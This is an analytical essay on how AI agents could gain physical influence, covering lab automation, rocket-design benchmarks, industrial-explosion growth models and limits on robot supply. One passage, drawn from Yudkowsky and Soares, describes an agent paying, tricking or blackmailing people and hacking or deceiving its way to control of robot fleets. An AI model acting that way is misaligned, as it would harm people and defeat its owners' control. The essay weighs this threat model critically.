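In an automated laboratory, an agent can direct equipment that already does the physical work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed experiments in such a laboratory, aimed at making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this technique, researchers take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a test tube. The cost depends heavily on the mixture of salts, sugars and other ingredients they add.

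GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and software checked that Ginkgo's robots could make them. The robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture produced, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The cost of the test protein fell to $422 per gram, about 40% below the $698 of the best earlier method.

People still prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines and improved the laboratory procedures. They had also chosen a convenient problem. The protein glows, so a machine can easily measure the yield, and a failed mixture costs little. The robots could test about 6,000 mixtures per round, which avoids much of the delay that Kelly and Amodei describe. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and it tested only one protein in one system. Researchers could find out how much GPT-5's judgement contributed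 by having a conventional optimisation program choose the same number of mixtures and comparing the results.

The measurement was harder to interpret in an earlier case, the A-Lab, which a group led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley, California, described in *Nature* in 2023. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. Software read the X-ray patterns and suggested a new recipe when one failed. The group reported that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as new.

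Chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave then checked the products one by one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element had its own place in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share places. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials of this kind. Ceder's group defended the work but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

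The A-Lab's robots ran for over two weeks and produced real powders, but its software failed to recognise what they had made. This was a failure of perception, even though the X-ray detector worked, and it was worse than an ordinary mistake because the system recorded it as a success. The A-Lab used older, specialised software, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a language model of 2026 would read the same X-ray patterns.

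### Designing a rocket

Engineering design is mostly desk work, but the designs have to obey physics. In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds tested how well language models do this work. In his benchmark, RocketBench, a model designs a high-powered amateur rocket, choosing parts such as its motor, body, fins and parachute. A detailed simulator flies the design and returns the results, which the model can use to revise it. In one task the rocket has to reach a set altitude, and in a harder one it has to land at a set spot.

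The leading models of the time had extensive knowledge of rockets and often produced a reasonable first design. They were worse at using the simulator's results to improve it, and their scores levelled off below those of human experts. This looks more like Claudius's trouble with discounts than a lack of knowledge, because the models had feedback on what was wrong and did not use it well.

Simonds then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on the simulator's scores. It beat both the leading models and the human experts. Training could therefore remove a weakness in learning from results, at least on these two tasks. But the training relied on a great many simulated flights, which cost almost nothing, and a builder could not afford to lose that many real rockets. The simulator also models the rocket as designed, so it would not reveal a construction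 fault such as a badly glued fin.

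## How competence would turn into physical influence

An agent that designs an excellent rocket still needs a person or machine to build it. Its physical influence depends on the machines, materials and helpers it can get, as well as on its competence.

### People, connected machines and new robots

Software could affect the physical world by getting people to work for it, controlling machines already on a network, or having robots built for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an answer on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that being on a computer does little to limit an agent with internet access.

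Such an agent could pay, trick or blackmail people, or simply ask them for help. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. They mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another model that unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, many users demanded it back.

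The people in these cases only gave up an evening or wrote a complaint, whereas building a bridge takes months of skilled work from people who expect wages. Andon Labs' shop agent did hire staff, but the company employs them and guarantees their pay. The ChatGPT-4o case also shows that a model's owner can switch it off.

If Anyone Builds It suggests that AI companies might willingly put their systems in charge of robot fleets, and that a clever agent could also take over robots by hacking or deception. But a robot can do only the work it was built for. A warehouse robot that carries shelves cannot replace its own worn wheel, and its owner can cut the power.

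An obvious objection is that each of these routes depends on people who can refuse. Workers can quit, suppliers can turn down orders and officials can withhold permits. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can ask someone else. Suppose it needs one steel supplier, and each of 50 suppliers has a 10% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

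1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Now suppose a project needs the consent of 20 different parties, none of whom it can replace, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

An agent can buy steel even if most suppliers distrust it, since it needs only one willing seller. But it may not be able to build a bridge, which needs landowners, planners and inspectors to all agree. Even buying steel could become impossible if a new law or a public warning made every supplier refuse at once.

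### From directed workers to robot factories

AI's dependence on people might shrink over time. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how robot factories could build more and better robot factories once AI can do human cognitive work. They call their paper a rough research note and divide the process into three stages.

| Stage | Estimated speed | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
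| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold within a few years | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Robots replace human workers | Robots double about once a year | What factories produce compared with what their equipment is worth |
| Nanotechnology, or machines on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks | How fast flies and rats multiply |

In the stage of directed human labour, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system would advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as office workers lost their jobs to AI. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round to about 10.

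The evidence for the individual factors is better than the evidence for multiplying them. Studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, but advice may not close that gap. In the biology trial, advice from language models gave beginners no clear advantage. Doubling the workforce also adds little output if there are no cranes for the new workers to drive. And this stage depends entirely on people, who would have to put up with constant monitoring.

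Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for robot factories on US manufacturing, which produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital in 2022. If all that value went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. They shorten the estimate to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night and AI management might make them two to four times as productive.

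They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice the pace of an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. After allowing for the expense of building new factories quickly and for savings on human office work, they again arrive at about a year. But at the end of their appendix they put the first doublings at "a few years", so the one-year figure is rough.

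The estimate for nanotechnology is the weakest. Smaller organisms generally reproduce faster. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. The fly is evidence that something with a brain can copy itself quickly, but not that it could build a crane. Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew. Depending on the trend they use, the eventual doubling time is anywhere from a few days to less than a second, a range too wide to tell us much.

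In the comments under a forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author accepts that it was wrong to call the biological figures an upper bound, because engineers might do better than evolution. The co-author also says the analysis assumes people reinvest everything the robots produce. If they reinvested only 20%, roughly today's share, each doubling would take five times as long.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

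Binder's estimate uses much more detailed data, from the US input-output tables. Every five years the Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers. For aluminium smelting, for example, the tables give the value of the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and Binder notes that in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

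A simplified economy with one product shows how a maximum growth rate follows from such data. Suppose that each dollar of annual output uses up 45 cents of materials and parts, that replacing worn-out equipment costs another 5 cents, and that producing it requires 65 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, so the economy can grow at a rate of

0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77 per year.

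At that rate output doubles in ln 2 / 0.77 ≈ 0.9 years.

With about 400 industries, the same reasoning requires matrices. Let x be the list of what each industry produces. A gives the inputs that production uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment and K the equipment each industry needs. If nobody consumes anything, an economy growing at the rate g satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

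Today's economy grows far more slowly than it could if factories also produced workers, in the form of robots and computers. Extra factories would currently have nobody to run them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robots and computers to do the work, investors could keep adding capacity.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* then makes the assumptions more realistic one at a time. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

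| Assumption | Plants used as much as now | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume about half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

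The headline estimate of a one-year doubling therefore requires people to reinvest nearly everything. Even a three-year doubling would be far faster than the current pace of one every few decades.

Binder expects robots to be cheap enough that replacing workers adds little to the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, and assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. At 40% of a person's productivity, the middle of UBTech's estimate for its own robots, payback would take 15 weeks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At the same 40% productivity, a $200,000 robot would take nearly two years to pay for itself.

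Computing costs are harder to estimate. Binder uses a middle estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, under which a $425,000 server installation could replace more than a hundred workers. But plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing power as he assumes, the same installation would replace only one or two workers.

In his August 2026 article, Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. His earlier calculations show a larger effect, with the same increase lengthening the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years if plants run day and night.

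Energy could slow growth too. Building enough to double the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels of oil that remain recoverable. Solar power with batteries could replace oil, but at the costs projected for 2030, the economy would take about 1.5 years to double, not counting construction delays. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* adds that existing solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another panel. To double within weeks, the minimal solar power system that Epoch AI attributes to Binder would need panels that take far less energy to make.

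The economy could not reach its maximum growth rate immediately, because it now produces mostly consumer goods and services. Binder models the transition with a planner who decides how much each of 71 industries should invest. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. At first, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so prices would rise and factories might even hire more people. Real investors would make mistakes that an ideal planner avoids, so the transition could take longer than in the model.

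The calculation assumes the transfer claim, so it cannot support it. Binder begins by replacing all workers with robots and computers. He would get the same growth rate even if no machine could line up a girder, because the tables list purchases, not skills. He acknowledges this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he calls the question of whether full automation will happen "a claim about technology rather than economics". He expects machines to have the skills because of the argument about remote operation.

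### How many robots manufacturers could make

Robot parts could run short. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most components, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint.

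Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six. If no other industry used any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit, since factories make about 2 million a year and each humanoid needs four. If each robot did as much per hour as a person and never stopped, half a million of them would add the labour of roughly two million full-time workers, a very small fraction of the billions of people who do physical work.

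The limit should rise as suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière expect enough reducers for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, or 5 to 15 million if demand surges. More dexterous robots would each need more reducers. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

Manufacturers can build a factory in six to nine months in China if they hurry, but usually need two years or more in Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Earlier emergencies suggest that production can speed up considerably. The annual output of American fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 before the Second World War and by a factor of 2.8 during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

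Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder's estimate of tens of millions within a few years is more optimistic. The estimates are not directly comparable, because Binder assumes full automation from the start, while Denain and Rivière assume human-run factories and mostly ignore the possibility of robots building robots.

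Binder's model could also miss a shortage of reducers, because it treats all machinery as one product and reducers are a small part of it. The tables contain no humanoid-robot industry, so he constructs one from existing industries, with machinery supplying 40% of the inputs and electronics 30%. But much of the work he has in mind suits robot arms, excavators and cranes better than humanoids, although arms need reducers too.

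### Rules, delays and tasks that still need people

Governments could restrict robots even if they were profitable. Binder expects regulation to slow their spread but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because production would move to places that allowed it. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he thinks output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. At that rate, a country with a two-year head start would produce about four times as much as its rival.

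How much regulation would slow growth depends on the kind of regulation. A slow permit need not leave machinery idle, because a firm can apply before it orders materials. But if a government allowed only a fixed number of new factories each year, output would grow by a steady amount instead of doubling. Competition presses governments to relax such limits, but they do not always do so. Several rich countries stopped building nuclear power stations while others continued.

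New technology also takes time to spread. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one side points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for over a century despite several technological revolutions. Defenders of faster growth can reply that earlier machines needed people to run them, so the size of the workforce limited output. This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if AI-controlled machines would not need those people.

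Binder thinks slow adoption would only postpone rapid growth. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference. He also notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. That comparison is weak evidence about factories, because anyone can try a chatbot in a minute, whereas replacing the equipment in a steel mill takes years.

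A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the growth model because it includes no probabilities for new laws, wars or technical failures.

Some tasks may also resist automation. If a share h of all work still needs people, and everyone moves into that work, output can grow by a factor of

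1 / h

before there are too few of them. In Binder's example of one task in 20, that is a factor of 20, or a little more than four doublings, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If people still had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold, or a little more than two doublings.

The formula includes the number of workers available but not whether they are willing to work. If every new factory still needed people to repair its machines, those people could stop production by striking, however many robots the factories had.
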